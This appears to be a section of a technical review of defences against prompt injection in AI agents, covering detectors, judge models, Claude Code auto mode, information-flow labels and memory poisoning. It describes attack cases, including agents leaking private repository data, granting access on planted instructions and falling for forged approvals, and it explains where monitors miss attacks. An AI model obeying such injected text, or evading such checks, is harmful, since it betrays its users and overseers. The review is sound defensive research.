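Pattern rules search for wording known from earlier attacks. They need very little compute, and a short list rarely flags harmless text, but it misses most attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes 75 handwritten patterns. Of the texts the patterns matched, 99.2% were real attacks, but they found only 14.1% of the attacks in the test. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tried five patterns on legal contracts. The patterns flagged two of 683 clean contracts from the researchers' company, Ivo AI, and none of 510 public ones. They caught 22.2% of the planted attacks, or two of the nine attack templates.

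A longer list of patterns brings more false alarms. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, whose rule engine has 93 patterns. The engine also converts look-alike letters and decodes Base64 and ROT13, which would close one gap in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner. When run alone, it flagged 6.05% of harmless texts.

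A match with a known indicator of prompt injection doesn't prove an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web data for such indicators and confirmed about half of the candidates as injections (15,387 of 31,206). Phrases used in attacks also appear in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples to score text as harmless or hostile. Several are free to download, and developers usually choose among them by published benchmark scores. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether those scores predict how a classifier performs inside an agent.

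Liu took two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran the correct tool calls without any model, so that every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled as hostile every result that had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied attacks inside emails, tables and answers to programming questions. These are seven of the fifteen detectors in the study:

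| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
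| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the attack columns, Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts.

False alarms on single results add up over a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, but 59.8% of tasks contained at least one false alarm. For ProtectAI v2, 69.1% of tasks did. PIGuard gave the highest possible score even to a tool's plain confirmation that it had updated a password.

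PIGuard's results also show how a benchmark can mislead a buyer. It came first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA examples, though none of the attack texts Liu used in the test. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as parts of tool results. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of the attacks whose texts were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that a detector works on input whose form resembles its training data. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on tool results with planted instructions, led on both agent benchmarks.

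Detectors' rankings by false alarms on AgentDojo roughly predicted their rankings on τ-bench, but their rankings by attacks caught did not. A team can therefore learn a lot by running a few candidate detectors on just its own harmless tool results. It may also lower the false-alarm rate by changing how it presents the text to the detector. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

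Even at Horizon-Labs' false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a session with 200 harmless results would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who can test new wording against the detector will evade it more often.

Detectors can also perform much worse on a different kind of document. Heimann and colleagues found that Horizon-Labs flagged 15.4% of their company's clean contracts and 11.8% of clean public ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught between 31% and 38% of attacks. Contracts are long, and each counted as flagged if any part of it was, so the false-alarm figures aren't directly comparable with Liu's. The per-contract rate still matters to users, because a false alarm on one page can get the whole contract refused.

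Hidden instructions are hard to detect partly because the surrounding text dilutes them. ProtectAI v1 detected three of four bluntly worded attacks when it received them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts into which the researchers had inserted those three. Splitting documents into smaller pieces might help, but each additional piece could raise a false alarm.

A host that runs its own model can screen tool results with less compute by using a probe of the kind Ye and colleagues built, which reuses activations that the agent's model produces anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual training method teaches a probe to rely on cues other than the injection itself. The harmless training examples come from other points in the conversation, so position and length can distinguish them from injections.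 A formula based only on seven such measures did almost as well as the probes in the standard test.

Kale and Vishwanath added better harmless examples to the probe's training data: the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. This cut the typical false-alarm rate across six open models from 59% to 17% on the clean moments and from 95% to 11% on the notices. The probe still flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. In applications it hadn't trained on, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89%. With false alarms this common, a probe makes sense as a first filter, but not as the sole basis for blocking a tool result.

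### A second model as judge

A general-purpose language model can read a result and answer a question about it, such as whether it tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. On the contracts, this worked far better than the trained classifiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the company's contracts and 5.0% of the public ones.

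Haiku's main weakness was that it flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless sentence, which asked AI systems to include the contract's effective date in their summaries. When Heimann and colleagues sent everything Haiku flagged to Opus for a second opinion, false alarms fell to zero on both the clean contracts and those with the harmless sentence. The pair caught 90% of attacks and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus to screen everything. However, the same team wrote the main attacks and the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on attacks that other people write.

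Liu's judges were much weaker. At a 1% false-alarm rate, two small open models from 2024 caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers caught. The prompt's wording also mattered. It asked about actions, and one judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the agent answered, such as by reversing the text. A developer who worries about both false answers and unwanted actions has to write a prompt that asks about both.

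A judge also takes time. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system, each review by a local Llama 3 model took 2.5 seconds. At that speed, reviewing every result in a session with 200 results would add more than eight minutes. And because the judge reads the hostile text, an attacker can include instructions aimed at the judge as well as the agent.

### Extracting only what the agent needs

The host can pass on only the facts the task requires, without deciding whether a result is hostile. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the host has a model specify the expected data, their format and their limits before each call. When the result arrives, a model extracts the data that fit and drops everything else. If an agent needs a colleague's email address and the contact tool also returns a phone number, a postal address and free-text comments,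 the agent receives only the email address.

The form checks in the previous section need a schema for each tool, whereas here the model writes a specification for each call. In tests on AgentDojo with three open models, the combined method kept average attack success below 1% and completed a moderate share of tasks. Fewer than one attack succeeded for every 100 tasks completed, compared with three to six for the best existing defence tested. All the attacks came from three stock templates. The model doing the extraction read the attacks in full, so an attacker could write text aimed at that step.

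As with form checks, a false value can still pass, such as an attacker's address in place of the colleague's.

Extraction is weakest when the task requires the text itself, such as summarizing an email. For these tasks, Yu and colleagues add a step in which the host shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the host rejects the text or has the model remove the part that caused the call. This check can catch a command to send money, but not a sentence that only distorts the summary. It would also flag an ordinary request that the user wanted the agent to handle.

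The separate model call in Claude Code's web-fetching tool is a looser form of extraction because its answer is still free text that the page's author influenced.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks both incoming text and outgoing actions. A probe scans tool outputs, including files, web pages and replies from outside tools, before they enter the model's context. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request, rather than blocking it.

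The other part, a classifier on proposed actions, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool outputs. Anthropic removes the outputs so that hostile text can't influence the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to upload a file of passwords, the classifier only has to detect that the user never asked for that upload.

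Under this design, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a tool's output from one it made up. It also doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project folder. A false answer involves no action for the classifier to review, so only the probe and the model's own judgement can protect against that kind of attack.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's first published tests:

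| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure represents nine misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate is plausibly anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

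These figures concern actions, and Anthropic published no separate error rate for the probe. Nobody outside the company can say how many hostile results the probe flags or how often it warns about harmless ones.

In August, before making auto mode the default on most of its plans, Anthropic published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It had hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, with tools supplied through MCP. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

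That is a very good result, but most of it seems to be due to the models. With no approval step, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex, tested alongside, better show what a reviewer of actions can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

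The attacks in the scenarios were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks and doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until auto mode fails. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

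Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, he noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that an outside researcher had reported a successful attack.

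### Human review

The August post also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

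People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a careful engineer looking after a company's database might do much better. But Anthropic found that in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, but such a high approval rate is little evidence that people read the prompts carefully.

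Reviewing a web page before the model reads it is a different task from approving a command, and probably a harder one. Microsoft's VS Code editor used to ask users to do this. VS Code's *Use tools in chat*, from the time of the November 2025 release, describes two approvals when a tool fetches an address. The user first approved contacting the site, then reviewed the content before it entered the chat. Listing a site as trusted removed the first approval but not the second.

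Whether users can review fetched content before the model sees it now depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its context and tools. In Copilot sessions, according to VS Code's current security guide, approving an address permits only contact with the site, and users get no separate prompt to review the response. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* confirms that the two-step check belongs to the older Local harness. Microsoft has deprecated that harness and will remove it by February 2027 at the latest, according to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*. VS Code's overview *Understand tools in AI agents* still describes a two-step process for all sessions, but the more specific documents agree with each other, so Copilot users shouldn't expect to see fetched content before the model does.

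Microsoft may have had good reasons to drop the second prompt. Few people will read a long page closely every time an agent opens one, and they can't see invisible characters or know which sentence will influence a model. Copilot sessions now offer an optional setting in which a language model assesses each tool call, and the user sees a prompt only for calls the model doesn't approve. As in auto mode, a model replaces the person as judge, and it assesses the agent's actions instead of the text the agent reads.

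Many screening systems still send doubtful cases to a person, and their published error rates can leave those cases out. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system can allow a text, block it or refer it for review. Without its local review model, it blocked 1.51% of harmless texts, but it blocked or referred 11.70%. The system referred 68.5% of all test texts to a person. Most of the test texts were attacks, so the share would be smaller in real traffic. But referring even 10% of harmless texts, roughly the difference between the two rates, would give reviewers 1,000 items a day in the illustrative organisation above.

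### The argument that agents may always fall for injection

Most of these screens look for text that seems out of place. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that future attacks won't contain such text. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no disguised command. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the department head actually approved the refund, which the agent can't determine from the email alone.

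Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of these factors, for instance by forging an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

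Suppose the agent has exactly the same evidence in two situations, one in which the department head approved the refund and one in which the attacker invented the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. Since the evidence is identical, p is the same in both situations. The agent falls for the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. An agent that always responds to the same evidence in the same way is certain to err in one of the two situations.

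The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, where the attacker can produce the same evidence as an honest sender and the agent has no way to verify the difference. It also takes as given which action is right in each situation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such pairs exist in every deployment, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

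The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem rules out an agent that avoids both paying fraudulent claims and refusing honest ones when the evidence for them is the same. An agent that refuses every unverified refund is safe from this attack but turns away some honest claims. The same limit would apply to a human clerk who received the same email and couldn't phone anyone.

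Their experiments support the argument. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authorisation the user hadn't given. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers read only the email, but the information showing that the claim was false was in the user's instructions. Better training wouldn't supply that information. Heimann and colleagues saw something similar with contract clauses that merely asserted that lawyers had already settled a question. None of the eleven classifiers could reliably detect these clauses, although the language-model judges caught some.

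Another experiment tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user hadn't authorised it to send anything. An attacking model rewrote its emails up to 15 times in each of three attempts, using feedback on how the assistant had responded. The original emails got the assistant to send a message in 0.67% of cases, while the rewritten ones succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. This shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. However, the assistant was unusually exposed because the attacker had a copy of its instructions, which told it to send mail without asking whenever that seemed appropriate. Any message it sent also counted as a success, even a harmless acknowledgement.

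The theorem doesn't apply if the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, because the two situations then produce different evidence. A digital signature or a question to the user can likewise confirm a sender's identity. Each of these checks settles only some claims, so a developer has to decide which actions are serious enough to require one. Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text can also stop an attack, even if the agent doesn't recognise the lie, but it will block some honest requests too.

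Clear instructions from the user also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's message combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed sign-off, neither model wrote to the outsider in any scenario. The same instruction reduced the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%, so with that model the host would still have to enforce the rule itself.

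## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted results

A host can enforce a rule such as "no outside messages without sign-off" without deciding whether any text is hostile. Such a rule is designed on the assumption that some hostile text will reach the model and sometimes work, so it limits the actions that can follow. As a rule of thumb for this kind of design, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* states that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an injected instruction.

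The host therefore needs a record of where the data behind each tool call came from. A provenance label is a mark on data that records its origin and how far the host may trust it. Information-flow control is a set of rules that use these labels to decide which data may influence or reach which actions. Such rules long predate language models. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, traces one of its rules to a 1977 integrity policy under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted.

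### Labels for trust and secrecy

Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label records whether the host trusts the source. The confidentiality label records who may read the data, either as "public" or "secret" or as a list of people.

When a model or tool combines several inputs, the output takes the most restrictive label of each kind. Output from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and output from public and secret data is secret. If the labels list permitted readers, only people on every list may read the output. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a context window influenced the model's next output, so the host gives the whole context one label and applies it to whatever the model produces from then on.

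Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could send the reply.

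Before each tool call, the host compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action:** allow the call if the context that led to it is trusted, along with any argument that needs to be.
- **Permitted flow:** allow a call that sends data if every recipient may read that data.

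A consequential action, such as deleting a file, has to satisfy the trusted-action rule. A call that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two rules. A user can therefore have the agent send a secret file to a new partner, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted, but an injected instruction can't trigger the same call. Harmless lookups need no check.

### The GitHub case, label by label

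In the GitHub attack, a stranger's issue led an agent to copy private data into a public repository. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. In Microsoft's version of the attack, the issue asks the agent to post private information as a comment:

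| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the model's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle the issue | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the public issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a comment on the public issue | | The host refuses the call |

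The trusted-action rule blocks the comment because the context is untrusted. The permitted-flow rule also blocks it, because anyone can read a public issue but only the project's members may read the private repository. Both rules apply however the hidden instruction is worded and whichever repository the agent reads first.

The refused call would have completed what Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Model Context Protocol (2026) treats this as a risk of the whole session, and a label on the context also covers the whole session.

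Some manipulation is still possible. If the agent had read only the public issue, the permitted-flow rule would have let it comment, because public data may go to the public. A stranger could then get it to post spam or bad advice under the user's name. The labels also rely on guesses about who wrote the text in each source. If a company copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, a host that treats everything in the repository as trusted will let strangers' text trigger actions.

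### Hiding untrusted results from the main model

Under these rules, an agent that reads one web page needs approval for every consequential action in the rest of the session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed at Microsoft to reduce this problem. FIDES stores an untrusted result in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. When asked to save a web page to a file, the model can pass the variable to the file-writing tool without reading the page, so its context stays trusted.

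When the task requires a fact from inside the variable, the main model can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a choice from a list. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. Alternatively, the main model can open the variable, but this makes the main model's context untrusted.

CaMeL, a related design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on what the tools return while the agent is working. This works for forwarding the latest report to a manager, which takes the same steps whatever the report contains, but not for completing today's tasks from a to-do list, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. FIDES can attempt the to-do list, but only by opening the variable, which restricts what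 the agent may do next.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. On ordinary work with the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, the added mechanisms for hiding and revealing data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

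These guarantees assume that the tools and their descriptions are honest. FIDES therefore protects against untrusted text that an honest tool relays but not against a dishonest server, so a host that uses it still needs to review and pin tool descriptions.

### Limiting where each value may go

A single scale from public to secret can't express every rule a company might want. For example, a company might allow salary data on the user's screen and in one internal folder, but nowhere else. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each value a budget, which is a list of the places it may still go. With ten possible destinations, a scheme with one label per combination of permissions would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labels, but a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

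When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's own settings allow. Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet, which it may only display, together with public news, which it may display or send over the web. The summary's budget contains only "display". Since each step can only remove destinations, no chain of permitted calls can send data anywhere that one of its sources wasn't allowed to go. An operator who needs an exception can issue a signed token that works once, for one specific call.

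ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changing, and it adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Each tool needs a manifest, a file that states which sources it reads, what effects it can have and how far its results may travel. The guarantee holds only if the manifests are right and the data pass through the proxy. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved a script that ran later or a chain of shell commands, where the proxy couldn't track the data.

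Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones on five models. Without ChainCaps, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and with it at most 4.8% did. Three models still finished ordinary tasks 100% of the time, and the other two did so 96% of the time. ChainCaps may interfere more with harder work. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless workflows, or 20% when the proxy reset the context's budget between tasks.

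Manifest quality mattered far more than speed or the choice of model. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and let every ordinary task finish. Those written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks, while naive ones blocked 27.3% and let only half the ordinary tasks finish. A company that buys such a proxy but fills in the manifests hastily could get little protection from it.

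| | FIDES | CaMeL | ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Labels data and hides untrusted results in variables, which the main model may open | Hides results in variables and fixes the plan without them | Gives each value a list of destinations that can only shrink |
| Guarantee | Every call satisfies the policy, or the host stops it or asks the user | Untrusted results can't change the plan | No chain of calls widens where data may go |
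| What it depends on | Honest tools, correct labels and policies | Honest tools, correct labels and policies | Correct manifests, and data the proxy can see |
| Cost in completed tasks | Up to 30% on AgentDojo, a figure for both designs together | See FIDES | 0 to 4 percentage points on 26 tasks |

The drawbacks of the three systems were measured in different tests, so they can't be used to rank them. Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of recorded attacks with Claude Sonnet 4, against 16.7% for FIDES, but they tested a simplified model of FIDES that gave each value one label on a single scale. The real FIDES can also use lists of readers, which express many of the same limits as ChainCaps.

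### Who assigns the labels

A dishonest server that could label its own results would label its attacks "trusted". Under the specification, clients should already not rely on a server's annotations unless they trust the server, and labels on results need the same caution. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memory, describes a workable rule in which the system sets trust according to the channel the text came through, and a source may lower the trust assigned to its text but never raise it. An MCP host that followed this rule would accept a server's warning that a result is untrusted or private, but would ignore a claim that a result is trusted unless the host had its own reason to believe it.

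Many servers supply no labels, so the host has to infer them. MCP's tool annotations include `openWorldHint`, which indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties. If the server omits the hint, clients should assume that the tool does. Microsoft suggests labelling results from such tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. This method is crude because the annotation describes the tool, not each result. For example, if a mail search returns a colleague's note and a stranger's spam, both get the same label.

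Several proposals would put marks on the results themselves. The most developed is SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to a November 2025 summary on the page for a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, SEP-1913 would let a server mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or showing malicious activity, and name its sources. Items in a list, such as search results, could be marked separately. Model Context Protocol listed SEP-1913 as a draft in March 2026. It was still a draft on 20 April, when the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed as an open question whether results should carry annotations at all.

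In the meantime, GitHub's server puts its labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP leaves free for extra data. Ordinary clients don't read these labels. The package behind the labels only defines them, and a separate service enforces the rules, according to the documentation for a May version of the package (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026).

Microsoft has built clients that use these labels. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the context, updates it after every tool result and checks calls against it. So far it covers only some tools on GitHub's server and none on other servers. The security module in Microsoft's Agent Framework also hides untrusted results in variables and provides a quarantined model. For servers without labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them, but for each tool someone has to write an output schema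 and a labelling function, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol itself.

### When an approved tool turns hostile

Correct labels don't help if the tool is dishonest and waits for the right moment. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools that behave normally for several calls and do harm only when a later call contains a particular combination of settings. Their defence, VISTA-Guard, judges that final call from the record of how the tool has behaved:

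1. The agent makes three test calls to the tool, including checks for consistent identifiers and checksums.
2. VISTA-Guard counts the warning signs in the replies, such as mismatched identifiers.
3. It adds a summary of the final call's parameters.
4. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scores the combination as high or low risk.

In one example, a document-editing tool answered the first test call normally and then reported a changed checksum twice. The agent then proposed exporting a shared document with change tracking off. The call included reassuring settings such as `safe_mode=true`, and a language model that judged the full transcript let it through. VISTA-Guard rejected it because the tool had become inconsistent shortly before a consequential action.

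Auto mode's action classifier never receives tool output, so it would not have received the checksum warnings. VISTA-Guard uses tool output but condenses it, mostly into counts, which leaves an attacker little room to pass text to the judge.

The best version of VISTA-Guard accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones on a benchmark of 1,970 cases. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 without special training accepted 22.2% of malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar tools from two other benchmarks, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. Its verdict is therefore better suited to requesting a closer review than to blocking calls, since it rejects about one in four harmless calls to unfamiliar tools.

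The counts also depend on the hostile tool making mistakes during the test calls, but an operator who recognised those calls could answer them all correctly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Text saved to memory

Many agents save notes, preferences and reusable procedures for later sessions. If an agent saves text from a hostile result, that text can affect its behavior weeks later, in a session that never contacts the original source. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests for this by placing two harmless sessions between the injection and the trigger and wiping the conversation after each one, so that the instruction can persist only in the agent's memory.

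The label has to last as long as the text it marks. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows the consequence in a test. An agent saved a financial forecast to memory, and a later session wrote the figures into a report. FIDES missed the leak because it had information only from the later session, where nothing connected the figures to their source.

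Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, measured how much difference saving makes. They planted hostile content while an agent handled one request and then made a later, harmless request that could set it off. For comparison, they also ran attacks that had to work at once. These are the average success rates across seven models:

| What the attacker planted | At once | Later, from the conversation | Later, from memory | Later, from a saved procedure |
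|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs a detail from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

In a case from the middle row, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent asked for a private repository's identifier and a collaborator's name, gave that collaborator access, and then listed the coffee shops.

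An attack that fails once may succeed later. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory, the attack succeeded 41.0% of the time at first, but 85.6% after the researchers triggered the failed cases again in a fresh session. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that a model may refuse an instruction but still leave it in memory, and that some agents moved risky instructions to more trusted locations while editing their own files. A host that relies on refusals in the first session would count an attack as blocked even if the instruction remained in memory.

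Li and colleagues simulated most of their tools, but attacks on two models had similar overall success rates, about 40%, in a real agent framework with working files, databases and web requests. The best defence they tested monitored tool results and blocked unsafe writes to memory. It reduced the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%, so other controls would still have many attacks to stop.

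Text detectors did worse in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where the best of four caught 14.8% of attacks when they first arrived and 36.2% when the saved text came back in a later session. Across five models, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. Planting false facts worked far more often (73.6%) than trying to change the agent's preferences (6.8%). Each test began with a hostile request to the agent, so these figures don't estimate the risk from tool results. The tests still show that where an agent stores text matters, because stored text that the system loaded automatically always reached the model in the later session, while text the agent had to search for reached it about half the time.

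*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) gives a simple rule with a proof. Once a session has read outside content, everything it writes to memory is labeled untrusted, and any later session that retrieves such an entry can't send data out. This prevents an incoming email from causing an outgoing message in the later session. But the rule also restricts sessions that retrieve harmless entries. An agent that saved a user's seat preference just after reading an email couldn't send mail in any later session that looked the preference up.

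A practical system therefore needs a way to restore trust. In *ClawMMU*, a note derived from several entries takes the lowest trust level among them, and only the owner can raise that level. In *PerMIT* (2026), the system shows the user the exact stored text. If the user confirms it, the system saves a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a record for each entry, containing the label, the user request and tool call that led to the text, and a signature that exposes tampering.

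*MemHarmBench* (2026) distinguishes a preference the user has authorised, which may properly guide later work, from a rule that an outsider injected, which may not. An entry's wording alone isn't enough to decide whether to trust it, since "Always copy the accounts team on invoices" could be either.

### Do labels make everything untrusted?

Models paraphrase and combine what they read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that labels can get lost in this rewriting, but that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work.

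Hiding results in variables, labelling individual fields and starting each new task with a fresh context all help by keeping untrusted text away from decisions that don't need it. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, no labelling scheme can keep the email from influencing the agent's actions, so someone has to decide whether to trust it.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels should reduce the number of approval prompts, despite the worry that users will face even more. Many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, while a host with labels can skip the prompt whenever a call satisfies the policy. The researchers also object to the 30% loss of completed tasks reported for FIDES and CaMeL, because the comparisons required the defended agents to finish without help but in effect allowed the undefended agents unlimited approvals.

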